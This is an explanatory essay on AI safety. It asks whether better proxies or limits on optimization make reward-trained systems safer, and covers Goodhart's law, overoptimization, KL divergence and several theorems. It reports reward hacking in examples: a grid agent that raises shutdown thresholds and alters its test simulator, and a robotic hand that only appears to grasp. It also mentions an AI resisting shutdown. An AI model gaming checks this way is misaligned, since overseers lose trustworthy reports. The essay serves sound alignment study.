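# Better proxies or less optimization: which makes AI systems safer?

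## What proxies and optimization pressure are, and the two views

Most modern AI systems get their behaviour from optimization. Developers pick a number that a computer can calculate, such as a score for the quality of an answer, and an algorithm adjusts the system to increase it. Developers usually care about something they can't measure directly, such as whether answers are true and useful, rather than the number itself, so they pick a number that usually goes along with it. Researchers call this stand-in a proxy. The true objective is what the designer or user actually wants, whether or not anybody can write it down.

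A proxy can be good enough to improve a system and still do damage when the algorithm optimizes it too hard. AI safety researchers agree on this but disagree about the remedy. Some want to limit the amount of optimization, while others want better proxies, which they expect to allow more optimization before the damage begins.

### A school and a language model

Suppose a head teacher wants pupils to understand mathematics and judges the school by a yearly exam. Understanding is the true objective and the exam mark is the proxy. The way staff taught before anyone paid attention to marks is the base policy (a policy is a rule that determines behaviour). The head then starts rewarding teachers for high marks, so they set practice papers. The first hours of practice probably help, because they reveal what pupils have not understood. By forty hours, practice has replaced so many lessons that pupils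 understand less than they did after twenty hours, even though their marks are still rising.

Optimization pressure is how far selecting for the proxy has moved behaviour from the base policy. In this example, it is the distance between the old lessons and the new ones. The turning point is the amount of pressure beyond which adding more lowers the true objective. Overoptimization begins past that point, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the regime where a higher proxy reward means a strictly lower true reward.

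The standard AI example starts with a language model that already writes passable answers. People compare pairs of its answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences by scoring answers. They adjust the language model until its answers score highly. The unadjusted language model is the base policy, the reward model's score is the proxy, and the true objective is an answer that helps the person who asked.

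In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of optimizing against a proxy. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and optimized a language model against the proxies. As optimization continued, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

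### Goodhart's law and its variants

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote it in 1997 about audits of British universities.

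Several mechanisms go under the one name, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four.

- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also chooses the largest errors. The pupil with the top mark probably knows the subject well and probably also had a lucky day.
- Extremal: selection moves into territory where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and go on rewarding length when the extra words have stopped helping.
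- Causal: somebody intervenes on the proxy, or on something connected to it, and so breaks the link with the goal. A teacher who alters grades in the register raises the measure and teaches nobody anything.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the measure. The usual illustration, perhaps a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

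These differ a good deal in how much harm they do. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional variant unavoidable, since any inexact measure has it. It can also be fairly mild. Gao and colleagues work through the case in which the true objective is normally distributed and the proxy equals the true objective plus independent, normally distributed noise. Each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average, this many points of the true objective:

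variance of the true objective ÷ (variance of the true objective + variance of the noise)

If the two variances are equal, the gain is half a point. It stays positive however high the proxy score goes, so this proxy is imperfect but has no turning point. Gao and colleagues mostly blame the extremal variant because their own curves did turn down. They did not expect the adversarial variant, because they thought the models in their experiments were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and they warned that their trends might break down once models could do so.

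### How researchers measure pressure

The usual yardstick for pressure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the optimized policy π and the base policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log [π(y) / π₀(y)], over outputs y drawn from π

For each answer the optimized model writes, we can calculate how many times more likely that answer is than it was under the base policy, then take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over many answers. It is zero if optimization has changed nothing. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

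A post by OpenAI illustrates KL divergence with repeated sampling. If someone draws outputs from the base policy until one falls inside a chosen set, the KL divergence of that procedure is minus the logarithm of the set's probability. Eight nats therefore corresponds to waiting for an output that the base model produces about once in 3,000 tries.

The simplest way to apply pressure is best-of-n: draw n outputs, score them all with the proxy, keep the highest. It requires no retraining, and its KL divergence follows from a short calculation. Rank every possible output by proxy score on a scale u from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale, while the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which comes to log n + (n−1) times the average of log u. For the best of n draws the average of log u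 is −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

For n = 16, log n is 2.77 and the subtracted term is 0.94, which leaves about 1.8 nats. For n = 8,192, the figures are 9.01 and almost 1, which leaves about 8 nats. Getting a little over four times the divergence therefore takes 512 times as many draws. This is why developers who want a lot of pressure turn to reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, step by step, toward higher scores.

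Researchers long treated the formula as exact. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n picks the better output nearly every time. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each output is very improbable and n is not too large, because the n draws then rarely include the same output twice. Long written answers usually meet these conditions.

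A more serious limitation is that KL divergence is a poor way to compare different optimization methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires far more of it than best-of-n for the same progress and the same overoptimization. A model can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds nats without changing the proxy score or the true score. A small, well-aimed change can also transform behaviour while adding very few nats. A turning point "at 10 nats" is therefore mainly useful for comparing proxies under the same method.

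### Christiano's story of measurable goals

Gao and colleagues could measure the fall in the true objective because they had built a stand-in for it. Outside the laboratory, there may be no such stand-in. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. The people judging it approved, so the failure lay in their judgements, and even a reward model that predicted those judgements perfectly would have rewarded the trick.

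In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, imagines that problem at the scale of a society. He contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob figure out whether he should. Persuasion is easy to measure, because one can try many tactics and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide has no comparable measure. Similarly, reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and reported life satisfaction is easier to measure than whether a life is good. People already find measurable goals easier to pursue, and machine learning widens the difference because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies for those that score well.

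In the story, companies at first serve consumers in order to make a profit, and later make it by manipulating them and capturing the regulators. Police forces lower the number of complaints and end up suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. For a while people notice and respond, by "improving the proxies" and by adding ad-hoc restrictions. Both remedies are thus already in the essay, and in the essay both eventually give way. The system becomes too complicated for people to repair by thinking about it, so the repair work also passes to trial and error, which needs an easily measured target of its own. There may be no moment at which everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, and for some time people really do get richer. (A second part of the essay concerns AI systems that come to seek influence, which is a different problem.)

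This scenario has no data behind it, and Christiano did not present it as the most likely future. In the comments under the essay, Christiano's median outcome was that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. The scenario also assumes that efforts to improve proxies fall behind the systems that exploit them, which is an empirical question the essay leaves open.

*What failure looks like* made one kind of remedy attractive. Perhaps a system should aim at reflective endorsement, meaning what a person would approve of after enough information, time and careful thought. If crime figures improved because the police were hiding reports, a system aimed at the figures would count that as success, but a citizen who knew the reason and thought about it would not. One version of the idea, older than the essay, is Coherent Extrapolated Volition, a proposal to aim AI at what people truly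 value. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, object that it is no easier to specify than any other statement of human goals. Nobody can observe the end point of such reflection, so in practice a system would train on somebody's estimate of it, which is another proxy with its own errors.

### The two views

The first view is that safety has to come from limiting optimization. On this view, nobody can write down the true objective, so nobody can calculate where the turning point lies before reaching it, and a better proxy only moves that point without revealing where it is. Maier and colleagues, who hold this view, want a principled limit, set either by stopping training early enough to leave a margin or by restricting what the model can represent. Turning points that arrive without warning, or that hardly move when the proxy improves, would support this view.

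On the second view, the turning point depends on the proxy, and a better proxy moves it further out. OpenAI took roughly this view in practice. Its researchers reported that on tasks such as summarization, they could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to match that. They hoped to go much further with better reward models and training methods. If they were right, then for a fixed base policy and method, the turning point should move outward as proxy quality, meaning how closely the proxy tracks the true objective, increases. People also need to be able to measure this quality before optimization starts, because learning that a proxy was good only after it survived doesn't help them decide how far to push the next one.

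The two views are partly compatible. Someone may think that better proxies make more optimization safe, and that a limit should still stop the system before optimization becomes unsafe. People can still disagree about how much more optimization a given improvement makes safe, and whether anyone can set a sensible limit without knowing how good the proxy is.

### What "any proxy fails" can mean

Mathematically, an imperfect proxy need not have a turning point, as the example with normally distributed noise shows. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends critically on how common very large errors are. People who say that any proxy fails under enough pressure may mean that every imperfect proxy has a turning point, and this may still be true of the proxies that developers use.

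They may instead mean that every proxy ends in disaster, which is a stronger claim, because a system can pass its turning point and still be better than it was before any optimization. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with the curve αd − βd², where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the level of the base policy at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. Between those two points, further optimization lowers the gold score but leaves it above the base policy's, so the result is worse but not yet disastrous. Beyond the second point, the fitted curve keeps falling without limit.

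Or they may mean that all proxies fail equally early, however carefully people design them. Only this claim would make proxy quality irrelevant. Suppose a task needs 6 nats of optimization, and the true objective starts to fall at 3 nats under one proxy and at 10 under another. Both proxies eventually fail, but the second lasts long enough to complete the task. Someone who expects the pressure on AI systems to keep growing, with nobody able to hold it at 6 nats, can fairly answer that the better proxy only delays failure.

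### Where oversight fits

Human oversight can either limit optimization pressure or improve the proxy. Overseers limit the pressure when they halt a training run or make an AI agent wait for permission before it acts. If they instead take longer over each answer, or use better tools to find its mistakes, they judge more accurately and so improve the proxy. Developers also improve the proxy when they collect new human comparisons during training and build a new reward model from them, which Gao and colleagues recommend as a way to reduce overoptimization. Evidence that oversight made a system safer therefore doesn't favour either view unless we know what the overseer did. Once a system trains on the overseer's approval, that approval is also a proxy, with a turning point that may come early or late.

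## Proofs about proxies that are optimized without limit

An imperfect proxy need not have a turning point, so researchers have proved only narrower results, each for a particular flaw in the proxy and a particular kind of optimizer. How far these results support limiting optimization depends on whether real proxies have those flaws.

### Leaving something out

A proxy may be flawed simply because it ignores something people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by a list of attributes. A person's utility, the true objective, rises with every attribute. Increasing any attribute also uses more resources, and only states within a fixed resource limit are possible. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

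Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value in that state. To prove this, suppose one omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy score, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. The score would rise, so this state could not have been the final one.

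Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality, because well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is at 5. If no attribute can fall below zero, fully optimizing the proxy puts revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a utility of 14.1. If every attribute started at 4, the proxy score would rise from 8 to 14.1 while utility fell from 16 to 14.1.

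That loss is hardly a catastrophe, but a second theorem gives the conditions under which it has no limit. The theorem requires compactness, which means that for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is closed and bounded. Moving far enough in any direction therefore leads to states that are either infeasible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns tend to produce compactness, because each further unit of an attribute then adds less utility or takes more resources. If compactness holds, fully optimizing an incomplete proxy will push utility below any given level, provided that the lowest possible value of an omitted attribute is low enough.

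### A world with two features

The condition about the floor turns out to matter a great deal. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows why with a world that has only two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can go below zero. True utility is x + y, and the budget is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best state splits the budget evenly, so 2ˣ = 2ʸ = 10. Each feature is then about 3.32, and utility is 6.64. Suppose beauty is too hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. Full optimization drives y to zero, which leaves 2ˣ = 19, so x and utility are both about 4.25.

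Whether this counts as a failure depends on where the world started. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2). Even from (2, 2), if the robot raises x as far as it can before changing y, utility climbs to 6 at (4, 2) and then falls to 4.25, which is still above its starting value.

Compactness holds in this world whatever the starting point, so it can't distinguish harm from benefit. Neth therefore considers the condition too weak. The theorem would guarantee a disaster only if beauty could fall far enough. If beauty's floor were −10 instead of zero, full optimization would end at a utility of about −5.7.

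Neth also considers compactness too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. If utility can never fall below zero, then every state the resource constraint allows has a utility of at least zero. These states extend forever toward less happiness and less beauty (the definition of compactness ignores the floors), so compactness fails. Yet an S-shaped function could squeeze x + y into the range between 0 and 1 while keeping all states in the same order, and optimizing the proxy would still drive the world into the same corner. Someone who thinks there is a limit to how bad things can get therefore can't use the theorem, even though the failure it was meant to explain still occurs.

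Neth suggests two replacements:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its floor.
- Actual Balance: at least one omitted feature is above its floor today, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its floor is worse than today's.

Optimizing a proxy without limit drives the features it omits to their minimum values. Under Minimal Balance, the result therefore falls short of the best state, and under Actual Balance, it is worse than the starting state. In the two-feature world, Minimal Balance holds because the best state has plenty of beauty. Actual Balance holds if the starting state is (3, 3), because no state without beauty has a utility above 4.25, but it fails if the starting state is (2, 2).

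Leaving an attribute out of the proxy can also be harmless. If the budget for happiness (x) and beauty (y) were x + y ≤ 5 and true utility were x + 2y, a unit of resources would always do more good when spent on beauty. The ideal state would then have happiness at its minimum, and optimizing a proxy that counted only beauty would reach that state.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Given that omitted features end up at their floors, the only further premise needed is that such a world is worse than the present one, and this is what Actual Balance assumes. Still, people can argue about the assumption case by case. In Neth's example, a university department maximizes its number of publications, and few people would deny that a large number of papers with no significance is worse than what the department produces now. The result also concerns only the long run, as Neth acknowledges,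 and doesn't estimate how quickly the decline arrives.

### Giving a value the wrong weight

A proxy can also include everything that matters but weigh it wrongly. Neth mentions this kind of proxy and sets it aside, but the two-feature world makes its effects easy to calculate. Let the proxy be x + w·y, where the correct weight is w = 1. At the maximum, shifting a little of the budget from one feature to the other no longer raises the score, which happens when 2ʸ = w·2ˣ. Since the robot spends the whole budget,

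2ˣ = 20/(1 + w) and 2ʸ = 20w/(1 + w)

| Weight on beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True utility after full optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (omitted) | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0.25 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

Omitting beauty from the proxy loses 2.4 points of utility compared with the best state. Giving it half its correct weight reduces the loss to 0.17, about a fourteenth as much. At a quarter of the correct weight, full optimization ends at a utility of exactly 6, the same as at the starting point (3, 3). With any weight between a quarter and 1, a robot that starts there can maximize the proxy without limit and still leave the world better off. A weight below 1/19 is too small to help, and beauty still ends up at zero.

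The difference grows if beauty can fall further. With a floor of −10, the proxy that omits beauty ends at −5.7, while one that gives beauty a weight of 0.1 still ends at 5.05, because the robot stops well before the floor.

These figures depend on diminishing returns, since each extra unit of a feature takes twice as many resources as the one before. If every unit of a feature took the same amount, the robot would put all its resources into whichever feature had the higher weight per unit of resources, and a small error in the weights could do as much damage as an omission. When returns diminish, people who want better proxies should probably worry less about exact weights than about whether they have left out a feature.

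### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for ways to make an incomplete proxy safe, rather than concluding from their theorems that optimization has to stay weak. One way is for the robot to leave every attribute the proxy omits exactly as it is, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. This is difficult because the robot would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has written down.

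A person could also watch the robot and, at regular intervals, give it a new proxy or switch it off. This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the robot destroys an enormous amount of an attribute the proxy omits, for a tiny gain in one it includes, before the person can react. Only switching the robot off immediately would rule out a loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot lowers an omitted attribute only to spend the resources on included ones.

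The person should then choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is roughly how much utility the robot would add by spending one more unit of resources on that attribute. For small changes, any increase in a proxy made of these attributes also increases utility. The person has to replace the proxy before the changes become large, so the robot must change the world slowly enough for people to keep up.

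In the two-feature world, the lower feature always has the higher sensitivity, because raising it takes fewer resources. If a person tells the robot to raise whichever feature is lower and updates the instruction after every small step, the world moves from (2, 2) to about (3.32, 3.32). This is the best possible state, even though every proxy left out one of the two features that matter. For worlds with more features, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the process reaches the best state if the proxy always contains the most and least sensitive features and the robot holds all the others constant.

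This remedy needs both a limit on the robot's speed and a proxy that people keep correcting. Neth objects that it also needs information people rarely have. Calculating sensitivities requires measuring how true utility responds to each attribute, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth prefers "chill optimization", in which people build the best proxy they can, optimize it until things start getting worse, then stop and try to build a better one. They then need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling.

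Even that can be hard to tell. The damage may show up late, or something unrelated to the optimization, such as a natural disaster, may have caused the decline. An AI system might also resist being switched off. And if true utility starts falling at once, the method only limits the damage.

### Proxies that can never mislead

A stricter standard is that a higher proxy score should never come with a lower true score, at any stage of optimization. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if some policy has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than another policy, and unhackable otherwise.

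Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because any increase in the proxy gains the owner at least one point in those two rooms and loses at most one in the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth more to the owner.

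The unhackable proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic with probability one half, and otherwise cleans nothing, has an expected proxy score of 0.5, while a robot that always cleans only the kitchen has a score of 0. But the owner gets 0.5 points on average from the first robot and 1 from the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the robot can choose from all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives all policies the same value. To calculate a policy's value, we multiply the reward for each action in each situation by how often the policy takes that action there, then add up the results. We can therefore picture policies as points on a map and each reward function as a constant slope across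 it. If the two slopes point in different directions, some small step goes uphill on the proxy and downhill on the true reward.

Considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because both sets still leave room for that small step. Unhackable proxies do exist when the robot has a finite list of policies to choose from. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a minor condition that the original proof needed, which is that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line.) Skalse and colleagues concluded that, in practice, developers have to prevent reward hacking by restricting the available policies or controlling the optimization.

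That conclusion is stronger than the theorem, which doesn't cover how much harm results. A proxy counts as hackable whether it misorders two almost equally good policies or the best and the worst. In the two-feature world, x + 0.5y is hackable, yet fully optimizing it leads to within 0.17 of the best state. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true score, which an optimizer is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

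*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less demanding definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if the optimized policy earns less true reward than the base policy. By that definition, optimizing happiness alone is reward hacking when starting from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2).

The quality of the proxy matters again once we measure the size of the harm. Suppose the proxy's estimate of any policy's value is off by at most e. Then the policy with the highest proxy score is at most 2e worse than the best one, because the proxy value can be at most e too high for the chosen policy and e too low for the best. No amount of optimization can make the loss larger. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this idea. It first removes differences between two reward functions that don't affect how they rank policies, such as differences of scale, and then measures the remaining distance.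 In environments with finitely many situations and actions, this distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

The proxy has to be accurate for every policy the optimizer could reach. Good results on a test set don't establish this, because optimization leads to behaviour unlike anything in the test set.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* has a similar result for world models, which are learned predictions of what an agent's actions will lead to. Apart from trivial cases, any imperfect world model will reverse the order of some policies. But large reversals can be ruled out if the agent doesn't plan too far ahead. Let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1, and count a reversal as large if one policy beats another by more than one point in the model but loses to it by more than one point in reality. If the model's predicted probabilities for any single step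 are off by at most 1 per cent (in total variation distance, the largest error for any set of results), no large reversal can occur as long as the agent plans no more than about 11 steps ahead. If they are off by at most 0.01 per cent, the limit is about 101 steps. Here a better model lets the agent plan further ahead safely, but reducing the error a hundredfold extends the limit only about ninefold.

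### How much information a safe proxy needs

Whether anyone can make a proxy accurate enough depends partly on how much people would have to tell the AI system about what they want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives a minimum for that amount. The result covers proxies that score outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. In the paper's setting, the designer fixes the proxy in advance, and the agent then learns everything about its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

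Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first, the contemporary value, is the value of acting without any knowledge of the environment or of human wishes. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would act badly but harmlessly, since it would probably just fall over. They think of this baseline as the value of the world before anybody deploys an AI system. The second, the primordial value, is the value that results when a superintelligent agent, one more capable than people at virtually everything, pursues a goal unrelated to what people want. They expect this value to be close to zero, since the agent might rearrange the entire world into some state that happens to score well on its goal. A catastrophe is any result below a safety threshold that lies between the two values.

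The paper's example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It earns rewards for reducing the number of outages and for passing safety tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading gets too high, so the agent raises the limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The agent scores very well on both measures, but the grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

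To avoid catastrophe, the proxy has to contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1 ÷ attainability) × D(threshold ‖ baseline)

D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with a probability equal to the threshold and one with a probability equal to the baseline:

D(p ‖ q) = p·log₂(p/q) + (1 − p)·log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The baseline is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The attainability of an outcome is the probability that a fully informed agent could bring it about by trying, averaged over all the environments the agent might be in. The formula uses the attainability of the most attainable outcome.

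For a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.001 and an attainability of one in a million, the first term of D is 0.5 × log₂(500), or 4.48. The second is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999), or −0.50. Their sum is about 3.98 bits, and multiplying by a million gives roughly 4 million bits.

Attainability has such a large effect because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be achievable. The agent effectively goes down the list of outcomes from the highest proxy score until it reaches one it can achieve. If only one in a million is achievable, it will typically pass about a million outcomes first. The designer can't tell where it will stop, so a large share of those million outcomes have to be safe.

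Four million bits is half a megabyte, about as much as the plain text of a novel. A person who chooses the better of two answers provides at most one bit, so designers who relied only on such choices would need at least four million of them, which would be expensive but possible to collect.

Marklund and colleagues expect the real number to be far larger. For a coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of everything it will observe, including future requests, data and test logs. They estimate that specifying one such record might take terabytes, and that a designer might need millions or billions of records to be sure that one is attainable. The total would be millions or billions of terabytes.

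The figure of terabytes is the weakest part of this estimate. By Marklund and colleagues' own analysis, D depends on how many bits it takes to find a safe outcome, not how many it takes to describe one. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would be enough to find one, however long its description. The number of bits needed would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

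### If rewards are not independent

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learns one outcome is terrible would then learn nothing about another outcome that differs from it by a single character in a log file. This rules out generalization, which is the purpose of training a reward model.

Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and partly relax the assumption in a second theorem, where they sort outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, so a judgement about one applies to the rest. The groups are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that attainability now refers to reaching any outcome in a group.

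Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not reduce the requirement much, although one might expect some member of a large group to be easier to reach than one particular outcome. If similar outcomes are possible in the same environments, then in any given environment either the whole group is attainable or none of it is. A group would then be no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the requirement in the worked case would still be 4 million bits.

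The requirement of 4 million bits depends heavily on this argument. Suppose instead that each group contains a million outcomes, and that each outcome has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one outcome in a group is attainable is then about 63 per cent, and the requirement falls to about 6 bits. Reality presumably lies somewhere between these cases, but the theorem doesn't determine where.

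Even the relaxed version doesn't allow for general principles. "Don't disable safety equipment" applies to electricity grids, aircraft and chemical plants, which would presumably be in different groups. An agent that understood the principle would learn about all of them at once. There may also be a safe outcome that is nearly always attainable, such as shutting down without changing anything. If designers could identify a group of outcomes like that, the attainability factor would be close to one, and the agent would be safe, though not very useful.

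Finally, the minimum applies only to a proxy that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. An agent that could ask questions along the way wouldn't need instructions for situations that never arise. Marklund and colleagues suggest that such continual learning could reduce the risk without making the agent less capable, but they leave open when it would be enough.

### A little optimization with a poor proxy

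The same paper contains a more encouraging result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. No matter how little information about human wishes the designer can convey, there is a proxy that stays within that limit and a level of optimization pressure at which the agent does better than the contemporary value. So even a very poor proxy can be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard.

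The proof starts with an agent that picks at random among the best uninformed policies. Pressure shifts its choices towards policies with higher proxy scores, while a KL penalty keeps them close to the original mixture. The proxy is the true reward multiplied by a small number η, plus random noise that is independent of the true reward. A smaller η means a less informative proxy. When the pressure is close to zero, each unit of it improves the true result by

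η × (average variance of true value among the starting policies)

This is positive as long as some of the starting policies are really better than others. The noise has no average effect at this stage because it favours bad policies as often as good ones.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists. The proxy in the proof has purely random errors, whereas optimizing a reward model that consistently scores flattery above accuracy could make things worse from the start. The improvement may also be tiny, and the proof doesn't show how much pressure to apply. However, the formula gives some support to the case for better proxies, because doubling η also doubles the initial improvement per unit of pressure.

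### Between the first step and the last

The Goldilocks proof concerns the first small amount of optimization pressure, while the theorem about omitted attributes concerns the state where optimization ends. The minimum of 4 million bits applies to an agent that knows its environment completely and maximizes its proxy perfectly. Turning points lie between these extremes, and none of the proofs can show where.

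A developer who suspects that a reward model ignores something important therefore has good reason not to maximize it without limit. But the proofs don't establish whether 6 nats of optimization would be too much, or whether training the reward model on twice as much data would make 10 nats safe. Both answers depend largely on how often the reward model makes very large errors.

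## Why the shape of a proxy's errors can matter more than their size

Two reward models can be equally accurate on average and still behave very differently under strong optimization, if one makes many small errors and the other makes a few enormous ones. To study the difference, researchers write the proxy score as a sum:

proxy score = true value + error

A reward model's score for an output is the sum of the output's true value, which is how well it serves the true objective, and the model's error, which can be positive or negative. An optimizer has access only to this sum, so it selects for large positive error as well as high true value.

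### Normally distributed errors

As in the earlier example of a proxy with no turning point, suppose that true value and error are independent and normally distributed. True value has mean 0 and variance 1, and the error has mean 0 and standard deviation s. The proxy score then has standard deviation √(1 + s²), and each point of it brings 1/(1 + s²) points of true value on average. The highest of n proxy scores averages √(1 + s²) × m, where m is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Multiplying this by the true value per point gives

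average true value of the chosen output = m ÷ √(1 + s²)

For n = 1,000, m is 3.24, so best-of-n gains about 2.3 points at s = 1 and 2.9 points at s = 0.5. The gain keeps growing slowly with n, and a better proxy gives a larger gain at every level of optimization pressure. The proxy with s = 0.5 needs only about 120 draws, instead of 1,000, to gain 2.3 points.

The factor 1/√(1 + s²) is also the correlation between the proxy score and the true value, which is 0.71 at s = 1 and 0.89 at s = 0.5. If errors are normal and independent, a developer can predict from the correlation how well the proxy will do under any amount of selection.

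### The same correlation with rare glitches

Now suppose the reward model scores nearly every output perfectly, but one output in 10,000 contains a glitch that adds at least 58 points. Each doubling in size makes a glitch eight times rarer. These errors have a variance of 1, so the score's correlation with true value is again 0.71. The table gives the average true value of the output that best-of-n chooses.

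| Draws (n) | Normal error, s = 0.5 | Normal error, s = 1 | Rare glitches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

Up to about 1,000 draws, the proxy with glitches does better than an equally correlated proxy with normal errors. With 10,000 draws, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one output contains a glitch, in which case that output wins. With 100,000 draws, a glitch is practically certain. The winner is then no better on average than an output picked at random, because the glitches are unrelated to quality.

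Halving the size of the glitches would raise the correlation to 0.89 but would hardly change the last column, since a 29-point bonus would still exceed every accurate score. Making the glitches ten times rarer would move the turning point from roughly 1,000 draws to roughly 7,000.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. The normal distribution is light-tailed. A value from it that is at least 4 standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1 per cent chance of being at least 5 above. By contrast, a glitch worth more than 400 points has a 51 per cent chance of being worth more than 500. When errors are normal, a very high score usually comes from a fairly good output and a fairly large error, because extreme values of either are very unlikely. When errors are heavy-tailed and true value isn't,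 the most likely source of a very high score is a huge error.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes best-of-n when true value has an upper limit and the proxy's error is independent of true value. With normal errors, the chosen output's true value approaches that limit as the number of draws grows. With errors whose tail falls exactly exponentially, it levels off somewhere between the average and the limit. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average. A higher correlation between the proxy and true value doesn't change which of these happens, but it changes how many draws it takes.

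The tail of the true value's distribution matters too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied errors that follow a power law, as the glitches do, with a standard deviation only 1/256 of the true value's. If true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, stricter selection can start to do harm at around the top 1 in 256 outputs. In their example where true value also follows a power law, but with a thinner tail than the error's, harm starts at around the top 1 in 4 million. If true value has the heavier tail, the proxy becomes an excellent guide among the very highest-scoring outputs.

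### Why a KL limit can fail

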